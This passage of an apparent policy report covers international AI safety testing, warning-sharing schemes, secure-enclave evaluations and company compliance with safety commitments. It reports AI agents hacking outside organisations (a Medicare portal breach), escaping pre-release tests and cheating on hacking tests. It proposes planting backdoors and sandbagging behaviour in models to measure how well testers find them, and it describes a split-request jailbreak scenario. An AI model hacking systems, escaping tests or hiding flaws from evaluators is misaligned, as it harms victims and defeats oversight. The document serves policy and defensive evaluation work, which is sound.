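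Adan and colleagues want each participant in a joint test to lead at least one part of it, including the scoring, and to have direct access to the models. They also want written access terms that last several years, and the right for participants to keep using the tests they helped build. Kenya, for instance, could lead the testing for mobile-money fraud, run the tests on its own machines and publish the results separately. This arrangement would cost more than sending transcripts to Nairobi for grading, but Kenya could then test the next model without waiting for another joint exercise.

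### What joint work adds to testing by one institute

The clearest benefit of joint testing is that it covers more languages. No single institute is likely to employ people who can judge an agent's behaviour in Telugu, Farsi, Korean and Kiswahili and also know the local laws. The exercises found failures that an English test would have missed. For example, the agents would send a phishing message in Telugu.

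Joint work has also made results easier to compare, but sharing tools can hide errors. In November 2024, the institutes discovered Singapore's problem because each had built its own version of the test and the scores didn't match. In the later exercises they saved time by sharing instructions and software, but if three teams use the same faulty program, their results will match and nobody will look for the fault. Australia and Japan provided a partial check in February 2025 by repeating some of the language tests on their own systems.

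Institutes can be more likely to find a flaw if they test independently. Suppose each of three institutes has a 50% chance of finding a certain flaw. If their chances of missing it are independent, the probability that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. If all three run the same test in the same way, the probability stays close to 50%. The best arrangement may be for the institutes to agree on what to measure and how to report it, while at least two of them build the test separately.

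The effect of joint testing on trust is harder to judge, because nobody seems to have measured it. A Kenyan minister, for example, may be more willing to believe a result that Kenyan staff helped to grade.

An institute testing alone can act faster and use its most sensitive tests. In December 2026, UK AISI reported that two of OpenAI's strongest models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, with the models' safeguards off and nobody defending the network. A government can learn far more about current danger from that result than from the Network's three exercises.

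Nothing in the Network's published reports suggests that a joint exercise has led a company to delay or change a release, or a government to ask for that. The members tested familiar risks on public benchmarks, mostly with open-weight models, and did not design the exercises to influence releases. Two institutes can test a model together before its release, as the British and American institutes did with Claude. A group of ten would find it hard to translate, run and grade a test in the week or less that a developer sometimes allows. It might manage if a partner repeated only the most important part of the test, the developer agreed, and the partner could keep the model secure.

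Adan and colleagues looked for a later published exercise and had found none by October 2026. The members have kept meeting and have finished their guide, but it is based on tests from 2025 and needs to be tried on the much stronger agents of 2026. A fourth exercise would be the obvious way to try it.

### Testing whether joint tests catch more

The three exercises can't show whether joint testing finds dangers that a single institute would miss, because no institute examined the same models alone with the same resources. Researchers could find out by planting flaws in copies of open-weight models. They might train one copy to reveal passwords when a user asks in Kiswahili, another to do badly on hacking tasks that look like a test, and a third to drop its safeguards when it reads a certain phrase. Only the researchers would know which flaws were in which copy.

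They would then give the copies to three sets of testers: a single institute, a group of institutes that shared one plan and one testing system, and a group whose members worked separately and combined their findings at the end. Each set would get the same total staff time, computing and access to the models, so that a group wouldn't find more flaws only because it had more people. The researchers would count the flaws each set found, the false alarms it raised and the days it took to report each flaw.

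The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose a single institute finds half the flaws and a group finds 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 90 flaws for each set of testers. They could put several flaws in each model, but would then need somewhat more in total, because a team that understands a model well may find all the flaws in it. The researchers should also report each type of flaw separately, because the mix would affect the result. If many flaws appeared only in less common languages, for example, a group would almost certainly find more flaws overall.

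The Network could start more cheaply in its next exercise by having each institute send its list of findings to someone outside the exercise before the institutes compare notes. If one institute's list already contained everything the others had found, the joint work would have confirmed that institute's results but found nothing new. If several lists contained serious flaws that appeared on no other list, governments would have a good reason to pay for more joint tests.

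## What can be shared without exposing secrets or dangerous knowledge

The Network's members mostly tested open-weight models on public benchmarks, so they had few secrets to protect. Warnings about the strongest models are harder to share. To fix its filter, a developer needs the exact prompts that got past it, but a criminal could use the same prompts. Rivals who read that an unreleased model is good at biology learn how far its developer has got. If a government explains how it knows that a gang is trying to steal a model, the gang may identify the informant.

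Testing methods can be sensitive too, because a better way to measure a dangerous ability may also be a better way to use it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of telling a model to "think step by step". Evaluators use this instruction to draw out a model's full ability, but it also improves performance on many tasks, and some developers have built it into their products.

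Each extra recipient makes a leak more likely. If every government that receives a secret has an independent 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98^*n* for *n* governments, or about 6% for three, 18% for ten and 98% for all 193 UN members. Real governments differ in how well they keep secrets, but a global institution would have to remove more information from its warnings than a small network would.

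### What the British and American institutes should share

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, sorted 14 kinds of information by whether the two institutes should share them with the rest of the Network. The sorting depends on whether the information includes a company's secrets and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or endanger national security. If neither is true, the institutes should share the information. If either is true, they should withhold it from the Network for now, though they might share it with a trusted ally. They should decide less certain cases individually.

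| Advice | Information | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Share by default | Lessons on running an institute; standards for evaluation and risk management; testing software; definitions of an AI incident | Helps other institutes and carries little risk if it leaks |
| Judge case by case | Early research; risk estimates and forecasts; detailed testing methods; test results for released models | Builds trust and shared understanding, but could guide an attacker or upset a developer |
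| Withhold from the Network for now | Test results for unreleased models; access to those models; weights and other company secrets; reports of cyber incidents at developers | A leak could help rivals or thieves, and companies might stop cooperating |

In this scheme, the results of pre-release tests move from "withhold" to "case by case" once the company releases the model, because they then reveal less about the company's plans.

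Thurnherr starts with information that would be useful to share but then asks only about the risks of sharing it, so a single "yes" blocks a warning however many people it might protect. Thurnherr wanted to withhold detailed reports of cyber incidents at developers because they could reveal a company's weaknesses to thieves. But in the 2026 Medicare case, the developer's own agent was the intruder and a Network member's government was the victim. A rule for such cases would also have to weigh the harm of withholding a warning. Thurnherr does allow less detailed reports, and one would have been enough to tell Australia which portal to check.

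### What has changed since 2025

Thurnherr assumed that both institutes had privileged access to information because leading developers operate in their countries, but warned that this advantage might not last. It has since become unreliable for the UK. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred everyone except American nationals from two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the ban covered foreign staff at American companies and cyber defenders in allied countries. The EU also lost the access to Mythos that Anthropic had offered it earlier that month.

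The government lifted the restrictions within three weeks, but Anthropic released its next model, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September without first giving it to UK AISI. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays the Financial Times' report that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American bodies did get access. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) describes fears in the UK that only the US government would review frontier models in future. UK AISI later regained access to new models, but it can no longer count on having secrets to share, and at times it needs the United States to share information with it.

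Thurnherr also assumed that an institute that shared too much would lose the companies' goodwill, and therefore their information. That is still true in the UK, where the companies cooperate voluntarily, but less so in the EU, where the Commission can now demand information from developers. The Commission must still protect what it receives.

### Ways to share part of a warning

A sender can reduce the risk by giving different recipients different versions. Cybersecurity teams already label information with the Traffic Light Protocol, which an international association of incident-response teams maintains. Only the individuals who receive a "red" message may see it. Recipients may pass an "amber" message to colleagues and clients who need it to protect themselves, and a "green" one to the wider security community. Anyone may publish a "clear" message. The labels work because people who ignore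 them stop receiving messages. They have no legal force of their own, so an AI institute would need to know whether a partner's freedom-of-information law could force the partner to publish an amber report.

Another option is to delay publication. Google's security researchers, for example, normally give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. A similar rule would work better for AI models that run on the developer's servers than for open-weight models, because existing copies of open-weight models stay vulnerable however long the finder waits.

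Secrecy about what models can do also works only for a limited time. Casper and Mindermann report estimates that open-weight models are three to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability. If an institute keeps quiet about a closed model's new hacking skill, anyone may be able to download a model with the same skill in less than a year, so the delay is useful only if governments use it to prepare.

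A sender can also describe a danger without explaining how to reproduce it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's plan for telling governments about a model that poses a serious unmitigated risk. The company might send the model's relevant characteristics, test results and planned safeguards. The list is sensible, but the assessors gave the company only half marks for information sharing because it said only that it "may" or would "aim to" share.

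*AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests giving this work to a dedicated centre, like those that companies in other industries use to exchange warnings about cyberattacks. The centre could remove names, combine reports from several companies and give some members more detail than others. Combined reports would help show trends, such as AI agents trying more often to escape from tests. They would be less useful to a hospital that needs to know whether its own supplier has a problem.

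### One invented finding, four versions

Suppose UK AISI finds that a popular model will write code to shut down a common type of water-pump controller if the user splits the request across a dozen harmless-looking messages. The code exploits a flaw that the controller's manufacturer has not fixed. An intelligence agency also tells AISI that a criminal group has been trying similar messages. The model runs on its developer's servers.

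| Recipient | When and with what label | What it receives | What AISI leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Same day, red | The messages that worked, the model's replies and the version tested | AISI's other test questions; the intelligence |
| A few trusted institutes | Next day, red | The messages, so that they can try them on other models; a warning about the criminal group | The developer's filter design; the agency's source |
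| All member states | Within three days, amber | The type of controller, the severity, signs of an attack, advice to disconnect the controller from the internet, and a contact | The messages and code; the filter design; the intelligence |
| The public | After the fixes, or after 90 days at the latest, clear | The type of weakness, the products affected, the dates and what the companies changed | The messages and code |

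The manufacturer would also need the technical details of its flaw on the first day. No recipient gets everything. AISI gives the developer the dangerous messages but withholds its other test questions, because the developer could train the model to refuse those questions without making it any safer. The trusted institutes learn about the criminal group but don't need to know how the developer's filter works.

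The label on the third notice matters as much as its contents. If AISI marked it red, an official in Nairobi could read it but could not warn Kenya's water companies. But dozens of governments would learn from the notice which controller is vulnerable, and one of them may leak it. AISI would accept that risk so that the water companies could protect themselves. If criminals began to use the flaw, AISI should warn the public at once.

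The members could send the amber notice to any national cybersecurity agency that agreed to respect the label. Otherwise, a country outside the group would wait for the public version, possibly for 90 days.

### Testing without seeing the model or revealing the questions

Where a test runs determines whose secrets are at risk. If it runs on the developer's premises or through its online service, the developer keeps the weights but may be able to see the tester's questions. If it runs at the tester's own secure site, the questions are safe but the developer has to hand over the weights. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that most proposals protect the model's owner and neglect the tester.

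Testers have good reason to worry that their questions will end up in training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence that roughly half of 31 models had been trained on leaked test questions. A contract can forbid a company to train on the questions, but the company could still do so by accident.

Trask and colleagues tried to protect both sides with a secure enclave, a part of a computer that keeps its contents encrypted even from the company that owns the machine. The test has five steps:

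1. One side rents the enclave from a cloud provider. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a temporary key.
2. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, based on a secret that the manufacturer built into it. Both sides check that this is the software they agreed on.
3. The developer uploads the model and the tester uploads the questions, both encrypted.
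4. Each side reviews the other's code. Either can black out parts, provided that software confirms the hidden parts use only approved functions, which cannot send data out.
5. After both approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whoever they chose in advance.

In 2024, the non-profit OpenMined, UK AISI and Anthropic took part in an early trial. The evaluation took less than two hours, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), but both the model (GPT-2) and the biology questions were already public. The 2026 trial used real secrets. AVERI, an American evaluation group, ran unpublished questions about weapons, cyberattacks and other dangers on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and Singapore's institute ran private questions about harmful content in a local context.

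The protection was weaker than the design was meant to provide. Google could not rewrite all its code using only open-source parts, so AVERI had to accept some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. Google also owned the model, supplied the cloud and ran the service that checked the chip's signature. An enclave protects its users only if the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer don't work together against them, and here the cloud provider was also the other party to the test. AVERI was still better protected than if it had used Google's ordinary service, but a government with classified questions would probably want someone else to run the machine.

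Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code reviews delayed the work more than computing power did, since the enclave adds less than 5% to the computing needed. The largest models will also need many linked chips, while this model ran on a single processor.

Enclaves can hide too much. The scheme in *Attestable Audits* (2025) produces a single combined result, which would have hidden the cheating that UK AISI found in the transcripts of its hacking tests. By contrast, AVERI's staff were able to read and grade Gemini's answers. A good agreement would let the tester do the same, while the developer sees only the final result.

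### What rival states could work on together

Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

Bucknall and colleagues asked which kinds of AI safety research might be suitable for rivals to work on together today. They assessed four areas of research against four dangers: that joint work would make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give a rival a chance to do harm.

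| Area | Main worry | Lower-risk work |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to verify claims about AI | Inspectors might learn about a data centre's security, or a rival might hide a backdoor in a shared tool | Tools developed in the open, with rewards for finding flaws |
| Shared protocols | A state might steer a standard towards its own interests | Definitions of an incident; standards for safety frameworks |
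| Shared infrastructure | A rival might misuse shared computing power or tamper with software | General testing software, such as UK AISI's Inspect |
| Evaluations | Methods might reveal weapons knowledge or improve a dangerous ability | Tests for false or biased content |

They judged verification and protocols to be easier for rivals to work on together than infrastructure and evaluations. This is expert judgement, since nobody has measured how much rivals leak to each other in each kind of project. The risk also depends heavily on the topic. Two rival institutes could safely compare how often models invent court cases in English and Chinese, but not how well the models find flaws in either country's power grid.

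Casper and Mindermann's 2026 agenda is somewhat more optimistic. Its contributors, all writing in a personal capacity, came from Alibaba, Huawei, Shanghai AI Lab, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It includes some risk evaluations among the areas of mutual interest, citing Bucknall and colleagues, who had been more cautious about evaluations. It also suggests that developers share filters that remove child abuse images and bioweapon instructions from training data, because no developer benefits from having that material. The biology filters would still need careful handling, since a detailed list of what to remove could show an attacker what to look for.

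*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites an observation that Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk evaluations have moved closer to American and British ones. If the countries' testing methods are converging, sharing the basic methods reveals less than it once did. Political distrust could still prevent cooperation, even if the technical risk is low.

### Checking an agreement without learning much else

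If rivals agreed to limit what their models can do, each would want proof that the other was complying, without letting inspectors copy its own models. The Open Skies Treaty is a precedent from arms control. Under it, states could fly over each other's territory only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution, so everyone knew in advance how much a flight would reveal.

An AI version might reveal only whether a model passed an agreed test. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes devices that could prove a test ran on the right model and at regular intervals during training, while keeping the model and the questions secret. If two states agreed not to release any model that can break into a well-defended network, each could run the test on such a device and show the other only whether its model passed. The result would not cover a second model in an undeclared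 data centre.

Rivals would also need better protection than Google and AVERI had. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars to defeat the checks. The Google trial used Intel and Nvidia chips, and Chinese officials would be unlikely to accept a guarantee that depends on secrets held by American manufacturers. Both sides would have to examine the hardware, and perhaps design it together.

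Human inspectors can keep secrets as well. Scher and colleagues, who proposed an international agreement to limit the computing used in AI training, point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which must take "every precaution" to protect commercial secrets and whose staff face criminal penalties for leaks. Member states have trusted it with satellite images and documents, including some about Iran's undeclared enrichment. But the draft agreement would have a technical body pass everything it receives to the United States, unfiltered, so other states would probably share less with that body.

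### Is filtered information too thin to act on?

Sceptics say that removing the company secrets, the intelligence and the method leaves only a vague warning that nobody can use. Europe had some experience of this in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its new Mythos model could pose unprecedented cybersecurity risks and gave a preview to selected companies. Politico asked officials from eight European cyber agencies about it. Only Germany's had opened talks with Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The agencies knew there was a danger but could not check how serious it was or work out which systems to protect first.

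A signatory of the Paris Declaration that decides which of its own findings are "non-sensitive" may also be tempted to hold back embarrassing ones. The recipient never sees what the sender removed, so it cannot tell whether the material was sensitive or only embarrassing.

Most recipients need to know what to do, and they rarely need the attack method for that. Software makers issue security notices every day that name the affected versions and the fix without including a working attack, and companies act on them. In the water-pump example, an engineer can disconnect the controller without seeing the prompts. The European agencies had neither this kind of practical advice nor access to the model.

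The reply is weaker when protection is disruptive. Disconnecting one pump disrupts little, but a minister deciding whether to shut down a hospital network will want to know how good the evidence is. Someone the minister trusts would have to see the full evidence and vouch for it. Such trust can survive political quarrels. After the American ban in June, more than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts called for lifting it, and the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that trust between the European and American cyber communities remained strong, partly because of years of joint operations.

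Countries without such partners would need a formal arrangement. The members of a network could let the recipients choose a second institute to read the complete report and confirm that the summary is fair. The sender could also give a reason for each omission and a date for reconsidering it. An institute in Nairobi would then know whether it was missing a password, a source's name or a fact that might change its decision.

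## Whether companies keep their commitments and obey the law

Governments that depend on AI companies for warnings and access need to know whether the companies do what they promise. The longest record comes from eight voluntary commitments that leading companies made to the White House in 2023, including testing models before release, protecting model weights and sharing information about risks. Fifteen companies signed that year, and Apple joined in July 2024. The White House did not set up a way to monitor whether the companies kept them, so researchers have had to rely on what the companies published.

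### The White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. For each company, they looked for evidence in what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers answered every question separately. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

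The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best, with 25 points out of 30 (83%), and Apple did worst, with four (13%). The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. The Forum's members are also among the largest developers and most of them signed early, so the gap doesn't show that the Forum improved their behaviour.

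Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average score was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Only Anthropic documented a programme to detect insider threats. By contrast, every company published what its models can do, which also helps to promote them.

The results on information sharing depended on who was supposed to receive the information:

- All 16 companies belonged to a forum for sharing information, because they had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Membership was enough to earn the point.
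- Nine showed that they shared information with other companies.
- Seven belonged to a forum that shared information about risks.
- Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with a government, through their testing agreements with the American institute.

Google and Microsoft have since signed similar agreements, so the last figure would now be at least four. But such an agreement shows only that a government can test a company's models. OpenAI had one in June 2026, yet Australia waited 84 days to hear about the Medicare breach.

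### The Seoul commitments

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 made an easily checked promise to publish a safety framework by February 2025. Ten months after that deadline, 12 of the 20 signatories had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* counts the other eight, including all three Chinese signatories, as having broken the promise. Some researchers count only six, leaving out IBM and Samsung. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, those two companies published other documents about AI governance or safety.

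Some frameworks also leave out the promise to stop work on a model whose risks the company cannot control. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the 12 frameworks and for halting development in eight. So two in five signatories had published a condition for stopping development, and that count includes Anthropic's policy as it stood before its February 2026 revision.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the non-profit SaferAI, examined the same 12 frameworks in more detail. It scored each one on 65 criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. These scores look worse than they are, because the researchers deliberately set a standard that other industries took decades to reach. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every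 criterion would score 54%, so most could do much better by adopting practices that already exist.

On sharing information with governments and other companies, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 scored 90%, while OpenAI scored 10%. (SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework.) All 12 companies scored zero on whether they promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

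The newest broad assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven outside experts graded nine companies, using 37 indicators and evidence collected up to 3 June. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral an F. The grades also cover things no company had promised to do, such as endorsing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence.

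The evidence behind the grades is more useful than the grades. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident, although it had signed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires such notification. Fifteen days after the institute stopped collecting evidence, OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal. Of the six graded companies based in G7 countries, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had answered the G7's voluntary questionnaire.

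### Pledges that changed

A company can also weaken a promise before having to act on it. The table gives three examples, the first two from SaferAI's comparison of successive frameworks.

| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, 2025 | Outside experts would test its safeguards; it would notify law enforcement "immediately" in an emergency | No commitment to outside testing of safeguards; it "may notify" law enforcement |
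| Google DeepMind, 2025 | One threshold was a model that could, for example, double the pace of AI progress seen in 2020–2024; three named councils would oversee risk | The threshold has no number; an "appropriate governance function" oversees risk; the company may consider how much risk it adds compared with competitors |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | It would pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time | No unilateral pledge to pause; risk reports, some external review and a safety roadmap |

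xAI's draft framework set specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking, and in August it published a final framework without them. xAI did not explain the change, so outsiders cannot tell whether it dropped the thresholds because they were badly chosen or because Grok 4 had exceeded them.

Anthropic's change attracted more attention because its policy, first published in September 2023, had been the model for others. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that frameworks of this kind became a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU. Anthropic (2026) said the new version kept what had worked and made its decisions more transparent. The company lists three further revisions to the policy by 26 May.

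Anthropic gave competition as a main reason for dropping the pledge. An executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. In a statement relayed by Firstpost, the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation. The competition argument has some merit, because if the most careful developer stops, others will still build dangerous models and the careful developer will have less influence over how people use them. According to SaferAI, the earlier policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones.

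Many outside observers nevertheless thought that Anthropic had broken its word, and some concluded that no developer's safety pledge was worth much, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause, and called this a "moving goalpost". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

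The critics are right about the pledge's value to governments. A promise to pause matters most when rivals are pressing ahead, and Anthropic withdrew its promise because rivals were doing so. But the company published its reasoning at length, which SaferAI contrasts with the unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind. Governments that know a promise has been withdrawn can at least plan accordingly.

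### What the binding rules have produced

The record of enforcement is too short to show whether companies obey the new laws. The European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models for four months, and California's SB 53 has been in force for eleven.

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. The Commission can fine a company for giving incomplete or misleading answers, which researchers running a voluntary survey cannot do. The Commission has also confirmed receiving at least one incident report, from OpenAI about the German wiki.

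By mid-October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) said the Commission was questioning the two companies about safety incidents. It is unclear whether the Commission has opened formal proceedings, and no fine appears to have been made public.

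Four months is not long for this kind of case. In December 2023, the Commission opened its first formal proceedings under another law, the Digital Services Act, against the social network X. It fined the company two years later.

The investigation must also settle whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from a test before its release. If it does not, OpenAI and Anthropic may have complied with the Act even though their agents broke into other organisations' systems. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The Commission has since opened channels for public complaints, for businesses that build on other companies' models, and for whistleblowers, so it need not rely only on what developers report.

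No investigation or penalty under California's SB 53 appears to have become public. Companies may have obeyed the law, nothing may have met its definition of a critical safety incident, or officials may be making inquiries in private. The state's first annual summary of incident reports, due in 2027, should help narrow down these explanations. SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack, and the law's author, Scott Wiener, has called that omission a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

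SB 53 also makes some voluntary promises legally binding, because the state can fine a large developer that does not follow its own published safety framework. SaferAI notes that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The risk of a fine gives companies a reason to promise less. For example, a company could write that it "may consider pausing" a dangerous model instead of that it "will" pause it, which would make the commitment almost impossible to violate. The EU's Code limits this problem by requiring companies to define measurable levels of risk.

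California could reduce it too by spelling out what an adequate framework contains. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that how the state carries out the law will affect AI governance well beyond California.

Some signs suggest that the laws changed company documents before anyone enforced them. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached, though some still lacked numerical thresholds or independent audits. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate document on complying with these laws, including procedures for classifying incidents and reporting them within the legal deadlines. Two months later it dropped its voluntary pledge to pause. The legal duties may prove more durable, but the evidence so far covers only what companies write.

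### What outsiders can measure

SaferAI scored companies' voluntary commitments, and Wang and colleagues scored what companies disclosed about keeping theirs. Neither could see what companies did in private, so a careless company with impressive documents scores better than a secure one that publishes little. SaferAI gives the example of Grok 4, which xAI released without a model card (a document describing a model and its test results) despite promising to share evaluation results. Outsiders noticed because the model card should have been public, but they could not have noticed a missing internal test.

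A company may have kept a commitment even when researchers can't find a document that shows it. Only one of the eight White House commitments required public reporting, and a company has good reason to keep details of its security secret. Mistral had published no safety framework by June 2026, despite promising one in Seoul. But it has signed the EU's Code, under which developers of the riskiest models give their frameworks to the AI Office. The AI Office may therefore have a framework that researchers counted as missing.

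The scores also can't show whether a promise changed a company's behavior, because companies may sign commitments that describe what they already do. To measure that effect, researchers would need to know how each company behaved before it signed and how similar companies behaved without signing.

Wang and colleagues recommend that governments make each commitment specific, direct it at the companies it suits, and require evidence that the public can check. For example, six months after signing, companies could report what they have done.

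Checking compliance that the public can't see requires an auditor with access to company records. If a regulator wanted to know whether a developer reports every break-in by its AI agents, an auditor could independently search the developer's logs, draw a random sample of 50 break-ins and compare them with the reports the regulator received. If the developer had reported all 50, the regulator could be about 95% confident that fewer than 6% of the break-ins the auditor could find had gone unreported. The auditor would still miss any break-ins that left no trace in the logs, but the audit would be much stronger evidence of compliance than a high score for the developer's public framework.

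### Influence without fines

An international institution would probably lack the power to fine companies, at least at first, but it could still publish comparisons of them. Companies sometimes respond to public assessments, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or their dealings with regulators, according to research that SaferAI cites. Between the last two editions of the Future of Life Institute's index, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed framework, but xAI fell from fourth to seventh and stopped answering the institute's survey.

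An official body could improve on the existing comparisons if its members agreed to supply evidence that only regulators hold, such as how quickly each company reported incidents. It should publish the answers to individual questions and be wary of a single ranking. SaferAI puts Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Both results are defensible because the assessors looked at different evidence, but a company could quote whichever suited it.

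Peer review of national regulators would put pressure on governments. In the OECD's working group on bribery, officials from member countries examine each other's laws and enforcement and publish what they find. In 2008 the group sharply criticised Britain for failing to modernise its bribery law, and Parliament passed a new one in 2010. The reviewers had no power to impose a penalty, but they added to domestic pressure for reform.

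Reviewers of AI regulators could ask how many technical staff each one has, how many incident reports it received, and how long it took to warn other countries. Some failings would be easy to find. EU member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which national office would act as the single point of contact under the AI Act, but only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026, according to Yicai. Reviewers would learn less about a country with no AI regulator, though they could still report that nobody there was responsible.

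Governments could also give access to something valuable only to those who comply. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, cannot fine countries, but it publishes a "grey list" of those with weak controls. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that being listed reduces a country's foreign capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. Inflows fall because banks and investors treat listed countries as riskier.

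If governments withhold a benefit from AI companies that break their commitments or the law, it should be one whose loss would not endanger the public. Cutting a developer off from warnings about new attacks would put its users at risk, so government contracts are a better choice. For example, Ghana, Kenya and Norway could agree to buy AI systems for their hospitals only from companies that report incidents to all three countries within three days. A large developer might ignore Ghana alone, but it would be harder to ignore 30 governments acting together.

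An institution could also reward companies that let approved testers examine their models and check their incident logs. Member states could accept the results instead of running their own versions of the same tests, which would save the companies money. The members would have to withdraw this privilege from any company that broke the conditions, even one with popular products, and they would need evidence strong enough to hold up if the company disputed the decision.

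Independent checks might also help hold companies to the promises they still make. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if other leading developers, including those in China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. According to the Future of Life Institute, neither company defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. An institution could propose these terms and check whether each company had stopped, without imposing fines, but it would need access to data centres in every country involved.

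## Whether the United States and China would take part

Inspectors would need access to data centres in the United States and China to verify a worldwide pause in AI development. By the UN panel's figures, these countries have about 75% and 15%, respectively, of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. An agreement that included the United States but not China could cover up to about 85% of that power, one with China but not the United States up to about 25%, and one with neither up to about 10%. These shares are a rough guide because they show where the machines are, not who rents them.

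The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks at the first AI safety summit in November 2023. Whether they take part in international cooperation today depends on the arrangement.

| Arrangement | Main purpose | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | Methods for testing models | Founding member | Not a member |
| UN Global Dialogue | Discussion among all member states | Takes part | Takes part |
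| Call for Control and Paris Declaration | Testing, incident sharing and early warning | Did not sign at launch | Did not sign at launch |
| Pax Silica | Secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths | Leads it | Not a member |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Development and cooperation on AI | Not a member | Leads it |
| US-China dialogue and alert channel | Talks on AI risks and warnings of incidents | Agreed | Agreed |

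### The American position

President Trump's administration accepts that AI has risks but opposes international bodies that could make rules about it. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, and added that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). He has argued that international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China, and has called warnings of an existential threat from AI a "HOAX", Stanciuc reports.

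Trump announced the switch to the term "super intelligence" in his September speech to the UN General Assembly, according to Al Jazeera's *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026). At the Security Council the same week, American officials rejected international controls.

Before G20 ministers met in North Carolina on 1 September, the administration had asked that no new AI oversight bodies be created. Stan points out that the administration was not offering alternative rules, and that Canada had signalled it would argue for balancing innovation and safety.

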